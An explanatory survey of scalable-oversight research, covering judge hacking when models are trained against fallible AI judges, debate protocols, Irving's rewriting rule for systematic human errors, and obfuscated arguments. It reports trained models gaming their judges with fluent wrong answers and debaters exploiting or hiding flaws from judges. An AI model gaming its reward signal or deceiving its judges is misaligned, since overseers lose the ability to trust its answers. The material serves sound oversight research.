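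*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested every three-judge jury from the five best of 16 small language models. The judges decided whether a solution was correct and could see the reference answer. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Laddha and colleagues attribute the small gain to the leading models making mostly the same mistakes. Some of those apparent mistakes could be errors in the automatic answer key, which no jury could correct. When judges criticised one another's verdicts, every panel was less accurate than its strongest member alone.

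These correlations are for language models. They may be much higher than the correlations between people, who differ more from one another than repeated samples of one model do. Designers could measure the correlation for people by having several judge the same debates, on questions with known answers, and counting how often two judges are wrong on the same question. If each judge errs 30% of the time, both will be wrong on 9% of questions when their errors are independent and on 30% when they always err on the same questions.

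## Training models against a fallible judge

Questions with known answers can show how often a judge errs, but this error rate goes out of date once a model is trained to win that judge's approval. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the judge approved, including wrong answers.

### How selection changes an error rate

Suppose a model writes several candidate answers to a question and submits the one the judge scores highest. Each candidate has a 20% chance of being right. The judge gives right answers a score of 8 out of 10 and most wrong answers a 3, and accepts any answer that scores at least 7. But 5% of wrong answers, or 4% of all candidates, have some feature that the judge mistakes for quality, and these score 9.

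With n candidates, the model submits one of these overrated answers with probability 1 − 0.96ⁿ and a right answer with probability 0.96ⁿ − 0.76ⁿ.

| Candidates | Submitted answers that are right | Submitted answers the judge accepts | Wrong submissions the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 94% | 84% |
| 50 | 13% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

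Choosing from ten candidate answers triples the model's accuracy, but choosing from 100 leaves it with almost no right answers. A developer who sees only the judge's verdicts would think the model was still improving. The judge would still accept only 5% of randomly picked wrong answers, but the wrong answers the model submits are no longer random.

The result depends on which answers score highest. If the judge accepted 5% of wrong answers but scored them 8 and right answers 9, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would almost always be right. An error rate measured before training therefore doesn't show whether any wrong answers score higher than right ones.

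Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that rewarded outputs become more likely. After enough training, the model's first attempt may resemble the highest-rated of 100 earlier attempts. Unlike picking from a list of existing answers, training may also produce new kinds of wrong answers, which no earlier test of the judge could have included.

### Error rates before and after training

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this change directly. Wang trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to produce solutions to school mathematics problems that a judge, another language model, would accept. Wang gave each judge the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, then kept it fixed. The table shows five of the 12 pairings of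 model and judge, all with the smaller model.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 33% to 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
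| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 33% to 2% |

No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points of accuracy on new problems at any stage of training. For comparison, Wang trained the same models with the true answers as the reward. The larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges' errors probably explain why it did not improve under them. The smaller model made no clear gain even with true answers, so its lack of improvement may have had another cause. But it finished at 32% with true answers, so the judges do seem to have caused the falls to 11%, 9% and 2%.

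Many of the wrong answers the judges accepted were simple mistakes in fluent solutions. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. Zhou (2026) argues more generally in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdict on an answer it can see does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

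Oversight of very capable systems would be especially difficult if hacking depended mainly on how far the model outperforms the judge. Wang's results don't show whether it does. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's own skill from the effect of its advantage over the model. Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, whereas scalable oversight is meant for cases where the judge is weaker.

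### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) used a weaker judge to train a much larger model on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts provide the reward. The model in training was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems, and the model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

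In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted, and this critic's reward was the share of votes against. The two copies shared their weights, so one model learned both roles. The researchers trained directly on true answers only in a third condition, and otherwise used them only to measure the results.

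Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate's gain over the baseline was only 2 points, about 45% of the gain from training on true answers, but Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts correlated less and less with the truth. With debate, both accuracy and the judge's reliability held up for much longer. In a field without known answers, nobody could tell when the baseline had peaked, so a method that stays near its best is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

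These results depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same experiment, reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. But the limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw properly. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate without such restrictions will by default end in judge hacking.

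The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge became unreliable sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique. A reply made no difference with the normal judge, which had stayed reliable without one.

### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

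Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training raised the solver's accuracy but made judge hacking worse. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the task was again competition mathematics. Solvers trained with debate ranked between those trained with consultancy and those trained on true answers in accuracy. After the first 50 steps of training with the longer debate protocol, the judge was right much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, and in the longer protocol it also spoke last.

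The researchers ran each protocol once and put more work into the instructions for debate than for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues add that the solver could already answer most of the questions before training. When Wells and colleagues used the 30-billion-parameter model as the judge too, the protocols gave similar accuracy.

A solver can improve while its judge deteriorates, as long as the judge still approves right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose 90% of solutions are right, and the judge at first approves 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 79% of the time. Later, under pressure from the critic, it approves only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are correct 27.5% of the time. The gap in approval rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 15, so training still favors right solutions, but less strongly than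 before.

Now suppose the judge approves 95% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 86% of the time, which looks like an improvement, but the solver gains nothing by being right. Training depends on the difference between how often the judge approves right and wrong solutions, and that difference can disappear even as the judge's overall accuracy rises.

### Which errors a critic removes

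*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) counted wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. It tested five pairs of language models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems and two on 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In consultancy, one debater proposed a solution and argued for it, while debate added a critic that said whether it agreed and why. Neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, which makes consultancy a stronger baseline than in many earlier experiments.

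Debate helped in three of the five pairs, where the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of the right ones. Elasky and colleagues regard accepting a wrong solution as the more serious error for training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The critics also erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions, so a judge that relied on the critic would repeat some of those errors.

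In the other two pairs, debate made no clear difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed in one of these pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% under debate. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful, much as a confident assistant did with some human raters in earlier experiments.

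Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, so their results don't show whether the reduction in wrong acceptances would last once a debater learned to exploit the judge's errors. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than later replies. However, replies did help during training in the experiment with a weakened judge, so a test without training may not show which parts of a protocol matter.

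### Language models in place of people

All the judges in these experiments are language models standing in for people. Selection works the same way with a human judge, so training against H would also favour wrong answers that benefit from H's systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. Kenton and colleagues cite some evidence from people. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can reward convincing but factually flawed answers.

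The warning also applies to recursive debates, which keep splitting a disputed claim into smaller ones. Carro and colleagues report a warning from Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win in these debates.

Error rates measured with model judges don't carry over to human judges. Knowing that a model judge accepts 99% of a small model's wrong answers tells us little about how many a mathematician would accept. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and their model have similar designs and training data, while a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways. Debate also affects people and models differently. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it helped people on questions where they had started below chance. Among language models judging without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to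 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

People also change as they judge, whereas the judges in these experiments stayed fixed. Someone who sees the same suspicious feature in 40 answers may start to look into it, or may get used to it. Neither the maths nor the coding experiments can show which is more likely.

The results apply more directly to the models that stand in for H. A run of 100 steps with 512 debates per step, about the size of the one by Wells and colleagues, needs 51,200 verdicts. At five minutes per verdict, a person would need more than 4,000 hours, so most verdicts would have to come from the model that predicts H. A solver could exploit that model's errors even if H would have caught them all.

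### An opponent rewarded for finding flaws

In the worked example, suppose a critic exposes 90% of the overrated answers. The ones it misses make up 0.4% of candidates, down from 4%. The judge's top pick from 100 candidates is now right 67% of the time instead of 2%, but its top pick from 1,000 is right only 2% of the time. A critic that never improves delays the problem until the model searches through about ten times as many candidates.

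A critic that trains alongside the model could learn to expose the remaining errors as the model finds them. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train gave results similar to or worse than the baseline. However, they also cite Gould and colleagues, who picked the best of many attempts instead of training and found that optimising the critic added little. The results may differ because training puts more pressure on the judge than selection does, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

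The critic's reward is also imperfect, because the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is flawed. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but this made no lasting difference, and late in training it rarely conceded. When they instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. The judge was apparently hard to persuade even when the critic was right. A human judge susceptible to rhetoric could have the same trouble telling a real flaw from an invented one.

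### Fresh human labels during training

Developers could also keep asking people about the model's current answers, and use their replies to update the model that predicts H. These new labels come from the induced distribution, which addresses the main weakness of an early measurement. If the predictor has started to accept budgets headed "fleet provision" that leave out vehicles, a few dozen labels may be enough to correct it, provided the people reading the budgets can see the omission. If they misread the heading too, more labels will only reinforce the predictor's error.

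Labels also have to arrive quickly. In Wang's experiments, the judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers had typically fallen by 30% after 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pairing. Elasky and colleagues point out that developers usually collect human labels separately from training, so the finished labels may describe answers the model no longer gives. Developers could pause training for each new batch of labels, but training would take longer.

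Kenton and colleagues expect updating the predictor to become less effective than debate as models improve, because it doesn't use the model's own abilities to help the judge. They didn't compare the two methods. People could also combine them by labelling a sample of debates, including some that the judge found easy.

### Held-out questions with known answers

Developers can test for judge hacking using questions with known answers that they kept out of training. If the judge's approval rises on these held-out questions but accuracy doesn't, that can reveal hacking. Wang detected it this way, as did Kenton and colleagues. Developers can also show the judge the trained model's wrong answers and measure again how many the judge accepts. These checks don't prevent hacking, but they let developers stop training or return to an earlier version of the model.

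A small test can miss gradual damage. Wang used 200 problems, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a fall of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Developers can also undermine the test by using it to choose among many versions. If 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, the best score among them on 200 questions will average about 76% by luck alone.

It is harder to find checkable questions that resemble the ones people need help with. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but there may never be a checkable answer to whether a tram justifies its cost. A model could remain accurate on the checkable questions and exploit the judge on the rest, especially if it can tell them apart. For tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth.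 This could catch errors that only the weaker judge makes, but not errors that both make.

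## Protocols that tolerate a limited share of wrong answers

Critics, fresh labels and held-out questions can limit the damage from a judge's errors, but some systematic errors will remain where nobody has thought to look. A protocol could still be safe if none of its conclusions depended on a small group of answers. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published such a proposal, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote "AI safety via debate".

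### A weaker assumption about the human

Irving starts with a procedure N that combines H's answers to many questions, such as the full tree of questions about the tram. N usually involves too many questions for H to answer them all, so debate checks only part of the tree. N would be safe if H made only random errors, but H also makes systematic ones.

N could in principle avoid a systematic error by approaching the same issue through different questions, but Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of a procedure. He looks instead for a protocol that is safe as long as H doesn't make too many errors. The assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. If E is the set of questions that H gets wrong, then

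Pr(x ∈ E) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

If μ gives equal probability to each of 1,000,000 questions, an ε of 0.1% allows H to get 1,000 of them wrong. If μ gives more probability to common questions, an error on a common question counts for more of the 0.1%. The designers don't have to know which questions H gets wrong. If they do know of a problem, they can fix it separately, for example by renaming a misleading "fleet provision" line in budgets.

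*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* had left a similar question open in 2023: whether debate could work if the oracle H made errors on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size. The paper proves a result about procedures that are insensitive to small shifts in H's answers. For these procedures, if the probability of each answer shifts by at most δ, the probability that the procedure outputs "yes" shifts by at most Kδ, for some constant K. H can therefore be slightly unreliable on every question. But if H reliably gives the wrong answer to even one question, δ is 1 and the result offers no protection.

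Irving wants an assumption that is plausible in advance, testable by experiment, and useful in a proof, which is the easiest of the three requirements to meet.

### The rewriting rule

The protocol changes ordinary debate by letting Bob overrule H on a limited set of questions:

1. Alice defends a claim, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a set of questions, R, whose total probability under μ is at most ε.
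3. Alice and Bob debate the claim until they reach questions for H.
4. If a question is outside R, H's answer stands. If it is in R, Bob can replace H's answer with any answer he likes.
5. Alice wins if her claim holds up under the resulting answers.

Suppose the assumption about H is true and Alice defends a false claim. Bob can choose R to be the set of questions that H gets wrong, because that set has total probability at most ε. He then replaces each wrong answer with the right one. The debate continues as if H never made a mistake, and Bob can win by pointing out the flaw in Alice's argument.

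Bob can also abuse the rule when Alice defends a true claim, by choosing questions that H answers correctly and replacing the answers with false ones. If the debaters are unbounded, meaning they can find the best move however much computation it takes, Alice therefore wins exactly when some argument for her claim survives every set of replacements the rule allows.

An argument can survive some wrong answers if it contains alternatives. Suppose Alice has two separate arguments for the same claim, and Bob can rewrite the answers behind either one but not both. Whichever he attacks, she can rely on the other, so the combined argument survives.

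Alice's defeat doesn't prove that her claim is false, since Bob may have won by replacing correct answers. The designers could run a second debate in which Alice defends the opposite claim. If she loses both debates, the protocol can return "unknown".

### One answer or many

In the tram example, the city should build the bus line because the upkeep budget doesn't include new vehicles. Suppose Alice defends the bus. Bob puts the question about vehicles into R and changes H's "no" to "yes". The tram's estimated cost falls from 540 million to 480 million, which is within the limit, and Alice loses although she was right. She would also lose if she defended the tram, because Bob could leave H's correct answers unchanged. The protocol therefore outputs "don't know".

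Asking more people about the vehicles wouldn't help Alice, because Bob can rewrite the answer every time that question comes up. She needs an argument that draws on many different questions.

Suppose Alice has records of 99 similar tram lines and argues that most of them cost more than 500 million. H reads each record and finds that 66 did. Let μ give equal probability to 1,000 questions, including these 99, and let ε be 1%, so that Bob can rewrite ten of H's answers. He can reduce the 66 to 56, but that is still a majority, so Alice wins. He would need 17 rewrites to defeat her. If only 50 of the lines had cost more than 500 million, he would have needed only one.

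Alice still has to show that the 99 lines are a fair guide to the one the city is planning. If H has to judge this, her whole case again depends on one answer, which Bob can rewrite. She might offer several separate reasons why the comparison is fair, but each could raise a similar question. An argument with many supports is therefore only as robust as the step that combines them, unless everyone accepts that step in advance.

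The supports must also be independent in a way that Bob's attack doesn't test. Suppose all 99 records use a heading that H misreads. H could then be wrong about most of them, far more than the ten errors the assumption allows. Bob could correct only ten answers, so Alice could win with a false claim. Adding more records with the same heading would make her argument look more robust without making it more reliable.

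### Choosing the distribution

Irving leaves open whether μ should be the natural distribution or the induced one. Designers can learn the induced distribution by watching the debaters, but they may not know the natural one.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally common natural questions and H answers 1,000 of them wrongly, so ε is 0.1%. Irving worries that trained debaters might concentrate their questions on the ones H gets wrong. If a debater chose all 500 of its questions from those 1,000, H's error rate would be 100% in the debate, even though it is only 0.1% on natural questions.

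Whether the rewriting rule solves this problem depends on which distribution of questions Bob's limit applies to. Suppose the designers measure H's errors on natural questions but let Bob rewrite only 0.1% of the questions in the debate. With 500 questions in the debate, he cannot rewrite even one, so Alice can win with a false claim.

If the natural distribution limits Bob as well, he can rewrite 1,000 answers. He can correct all 1,000 of H's wrong answers, including any that Alice relies on, so false claims lose. But true claims about unusual subjects also lose. If Alice supports a true claim with 500 questions that H answers correctly, Bob can rewrite all 500 answers. In general, Alice can't win an argument using human answers to questions whose total probability is ε or less. The protocol would be safe, but it would often fail to answer the unfamiliar questions on which people most need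 advice.

Using the induced distribution for both limits would stop Bob from overruling everything Alice relies on, but only if ε stays small. In this example, the assumption is true only if ε is 100%, which would let Bob rewrite every answer. Training may not push the error rate that high, but it can raise it substantially, as it did in Wang's experiments. The induced distribution also changes whenever the debaters do, so an ε that was once large enough may become too small.

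Natural questions may reveal little about the errors that matter in a debate. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to differ from human ones, and their outputs to be more correlated than people's because the agents share weights, data and training methods. Reviewers who mostly see human work may therefore have little practice at catching these mistakes.

A stricter assumption would bound H's errors in every situation a debater could create, rather than on average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires a similar bound for conversations with a single model. The bound must hold after every possible dialogue history because the model's answers can influence which questions come next. Such a bound would rule out the case of the 500 questions but would be much harder to establish for real people.

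### A frozen copy of Bob

Even if everyone agreed on μ, Bob couldn't list every question in R. If each question is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, and a list of 0.1% of them would have about 2⁹⁰ entries. Bob instead needs a rule for deciding whether a given question is in R, and he has to apply it consistently.

Irving adapts cross-examination, a debate technique in which a copy of a debater from an earlier point in the debate answers questions without knowing what happened later. The protocol saves a snapshot of Bob's internal state and uses this frozen copy, called Cliff, as the classifier:

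1. Alice and Bob receive the top-level question.
2. The protocol takes a snapshot of Bob before the debate begins. This is Cliff.
3. To find out whether a question is in R, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject H's answer to it, then resets him to the snapshot.
4. The protocol draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob debate the claim, and Bob can choose the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

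The reset makes Cliff's decision depend only on the current question. If he could remember earlier questions, he might reject very few during the check and many more during the debate. Alice and Bob act after the snapshot, so each can take Cliff's decisions into account when choosing an argument.

Checking Cliff doesn't require any human answers. If the limit is 0.1%, Cliff would reject about 100 of 100,000 sampled questions if he used his full allowance, and about 200 if he rejected twice as many as he should. These two counts are easy to tell apart. However, the designers have to be able to draw questions from μ, which is difficult if μ is a natural distribution they don't know.

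The greater problem is how much Cliff has to work out in advance. When the snapshot is taken, he has seen the top-level question but none of Alice's argument. She might defend the bus on cost, safety, noise or the experience of other cities, and each topic could lead to thousands of questions. Cliff has to divide his allowance sensibly among these topics before he knows which she will choose. An unbounded Cliff could do this, but a real model might not have considered most of the questions it would later have to classify.

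Irving suggests that Bob might build the classifier gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how to make this work. One could split the allowance between branches, for example 0.05% for cost and 0.05% for riders, but the same question can come up in more than one branch. If Bob rejects H's reading of the upkeep budget under cost but accepts it under riders, H appears to have given two answers to one question. If he rejects it under both, a simple count includes one possible error twice against the allowance.

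Real debaters also can't find every possible set of errors. If Alice and Bob are limited to small circuits (computations of limited size), Irving expects the protocol to protect only against sets of errors that have an efficient description. "Every budget with a 'fleet provision' line" is easy to describe. A large collection of unrelated misjudgments might have no description much shorter than a full list, so Bob couldn't correct them all even if their total probability was below ε. Irving thinks some version of the result probably holds under these limits, but he isn't confident.

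### Measuring the error rate

A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε experimentally, since many of the questions designers want H to answer have no known answers to check H's against.

Irving replied that more expensive answers are sometimes more accurate. If the designers know μ, they can give a sample of questions to teams with more time and expertise, and use the teams' answers to estimate how often the ordinary H is wrong.

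Suppose H and the expert team agree on all 3,000 questions in a sample. If H differed from the team on 0.1% of questions, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The designers could therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. To be as confident that it is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 expert answers.

Comparing H's answers with experts' answers reveals only the errors that the experts avoid. If H is wrong on 1% of questions and the experts make the same mistake on nine-tenths of those, the two will disagree on about 0.1%, and the estimate of ε will be ten times too low. The comparison probably works well for detecting misread budgets and less well for detecting mistakes that a whole profession shares.

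*Can we trust the judge* proposes another approach, describing human judgment with signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish true claims from false ones separately from how willing they are to accept a claim. The distinction could be useful because a judge who accepts nearly everything has a different problem from one who can't follow the arguments. But fitting the model normally requires some claims whose truth is already known, so this approach doesn't resolve the commenter's objection.

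### Setting the error rate by usefulness

Irving's other suggestion does not require measuring H's error rate. Designers would choose a type of work they want the system to do, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the system stops making progress, and then lower it slightly. He admits this option "isn't amazing", but expects to need it for many safety settings that reduce a system's usefulness.

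A higher ε gives Bob more rewrites, so the claims that survive are more robust. In the example of the 99 tram lines, Alice's argument survives up to 16 rewrites and fails at 17. If most useful arguments had a similar margin, the designers might find that progress stopped at an ε of 1.7% and settle on 1.5%.

Whether that setting is safe depends on H. If H is wrong on 0.5% of questions under μ, Bob can correct every error and have rewrites left. If H is wrong on 3%, he can correct at most half of the errors by probability, and Alice may be able to use the rest to win with a false claim. The designers would see the same rate of progress in both cases. This method therefore gives as much protection as the work allows, but that may not be enough.

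### How many claims would survive

The same commenter doubted that many claims could survive Bob's rewriting and gave the halting problem as an example. The problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop, and no algorithm can do this for every program. The commenter replaced H with an imaginary oracle that can, and let μ give every program equal probability. Alice claims that a program T stops. Bob can rewrite every oracle answer relevant to T, because these are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers. Alice then seems to win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

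The numbers support the commenter. If μ gives equal probability to all 100-bit programs, an ε of 0.1% lets Bob rewrite about 2⁹⁰ answers, so he could rewrite every answer Alice received even if she consulted the oracle a billion times. The same would happen with a human oracle if μ covered all possible questions of that length. The human answers would then contribute nothing, even if they were all correct.

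The objection is weaker if μ concentrates on questions relevant to the claim. With 1,000 relevant questions and an ε of 1%, Bob gets only ten rewrites, and an argument like the one about the 99 tram lines can survive. But concentrating μ also brings it closer to the induced distribution, on which H's error rate may be much higher. The designers need a distribution narrow enough for good arguments to survive but broad enough that H is rarely wrong.

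The commenter's example assumes that Bob chooses R after seeing the top-level question, as he does in the frozen-copy version. If he had to choose earlier, he couldn't aim his rewrites at T. He could still choose all the questions H gets wrong, since these don't depend on what Alice will claim. But training rewards Bob for winning, and he might win more debates by choosing questions that support many true claims than by choosing H's errors. Some false claims would then get through. Requiring an early choice could make the protocol more useful but remove the guarantee that made it safe.

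### Later work on fragile arguments

More recent theory also favours arguments that don't depend on any small group of answers, but mostly to protect against dishonest AI systems. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater splits a question into parts and the other gives probabilities for the answers. Under the protocol's stability requirement, small errors in these probabilities shouldn't change the overall result. The protocol still uses human judgment in the final round.

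*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single model that tries to convince a verifier without an opponent. The paper calls a procedure ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers it uses are changed. The fraction is counted over the questions the procedure itself asks, so there is no separate μ to choose. If the procedure asks 1,000 questions and ε is 1%, any ten answers can change without affecting the output.

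Chen and colleagues argue that this is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because a result that depends on a few fallible answers isn't very meaningful. However, they assume in their proofs that the oracle's answers are correct, and use the margin to guard against a model that lies about them. If H also makes errors, the margin has to cover both the errors and the lies. For example, if H is wrong on six of the 1,000 questions, the model may need only five lies elsewhere to exceed the margin of ten.

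Chen and colleagues also suggest making a procedure more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people, though a majority vote helps little with systematic errors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either object that too few errors would overturn the claim or choose a subclaim to debate further. The measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If the claim needs a majority of its subclaims to be true and Alice says that two-thirds are, ρ is about 4. If it needs all n subclaims to be true, ρ is n, because a single error would overturn it.

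Bob picks subclaims at random, with a higher chance of picking those that matter most to the conclusion. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each step. After d steps, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom of the tree is at least 1/ρᵈ.

Li and colleagues assume that H judges the final claim correctly, but their calculation suggests how many human errors a tree can tolerate. H's errors can change the top-level answer only if Bob's sampling has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching one of them. If Bob samples from μ, that chance is the errors' total probability under μ. The table shows this limit for ρ = 4.

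| Steps from the top-level claim to H | Error probability that could change the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.0001% |

Robust steps therefore don't guarantee a robust tree. Very rare errors may overturn an argument that is ten steps deep, even if it could withstand many errors at one step. Shallower trees tolerate more errors, but they leave H with harder questions, which H is more likely to get wrong.

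## Asking the human fewer questions

Designers can make H's answers to hard questions more reliable by giving H more time, bringing in a specialist, or having someone else check the answers. This is practical only when there are few questions, so several protocols have the AI systems do most of the work and ask H very little.

### One leaf out of a million

Suppose a claim rests on a binary tree with 20 levels of splitting, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 87,000 hours, or more than 40 working years.

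When Alice and Bob debate the claim, Bob picks a disputed part at each level. After 20 choices, they disagree about a single leaf, which goes to H. H could spend 100 hours on that leaf and use only about 0.1% of the time needed for the whole tree.

This works only if Bob can find a false leaf when there is one. The original analysis of debate assumed that both debaters play perfectly, which could require an enormous amount of computation.

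### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* limits how much computation an honest debater needs. It treats a task as a procedure of T steps, some of which involve asking H a question. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the result of every step, and Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The verifier, an ordinary program, checks only that step, and it asks H a question only if the step includes one.

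The first theorems assume that H always gives the same reply to the same question. An honest debater then always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of questions for H doesn't grow with T. The debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than T.

The protocol saves human time but not the debaters' time. In the tree with a million leaves, Alice has to write out every leaf claim and Bob has to examine them. The theorems also cover only arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time.

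Another theorem allows H's replies to vary, as long as each is an independent random draw. The paper illustrates it with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates a 75% probability that a rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges her, the verifier asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

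The number of replies still doesn't depend on T, but it can be far too large. It grows with K², where K is a constant that limits how much small changes in H's answers can change the final result. With K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million replies to the disputed question, because the verifier has to detect errors as small as 1 in 600 in Alice's estimate. Even then, the theorem guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. Taking the majority of about 130 independent debates would raise that to roughly 99%. A practical version could use a much rougher estimate, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

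### Obfuscated arguments

If Alice doesn't write out every leaf, she can mislead Bob by splitting an easy question into hard ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. If the number is 8,633, Bob can quickly find the factor 89 and pick the interval that contains it. But if the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, no known method would let him find a factor in a reasonable time.

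Both debaters can still run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false but not which one. If he guesses at each of 20 binary splits, he reaches the single false leaf in only one debate out of 1,048,576. In the others, H correctly confirms a true leaf and Alice wins. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and according to the paper, such arguments also emerged naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

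In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) splits a claim into parts. Bob (the estimator) gives a probability for each part and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses which part to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she has the direction right, she earns more the further off his estimate is.

Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, it can be off by only 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw from both debaters. H answers only in the final round, when the protocol compares that answer with Bob's last estimate.

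The main theorem concerns a tree with d levels of splitting, where ρ again measures how easily errors in the parts can overturn a claim. It has two halves:

- *An honest Alice can win.* If she can answer every part correctly and her argument has stability ρ throughout, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- *A dishonest Alice earns less.* For any strategy she uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here p is the share of top-level questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation.

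Bob's computation is a limited multiple of Alice's, but when each claim has q parts, the multiple includes a factor of 2³ᑫ. That is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the protocol suits trees that split each claim into only a few parts. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The error had affected the main theorem.

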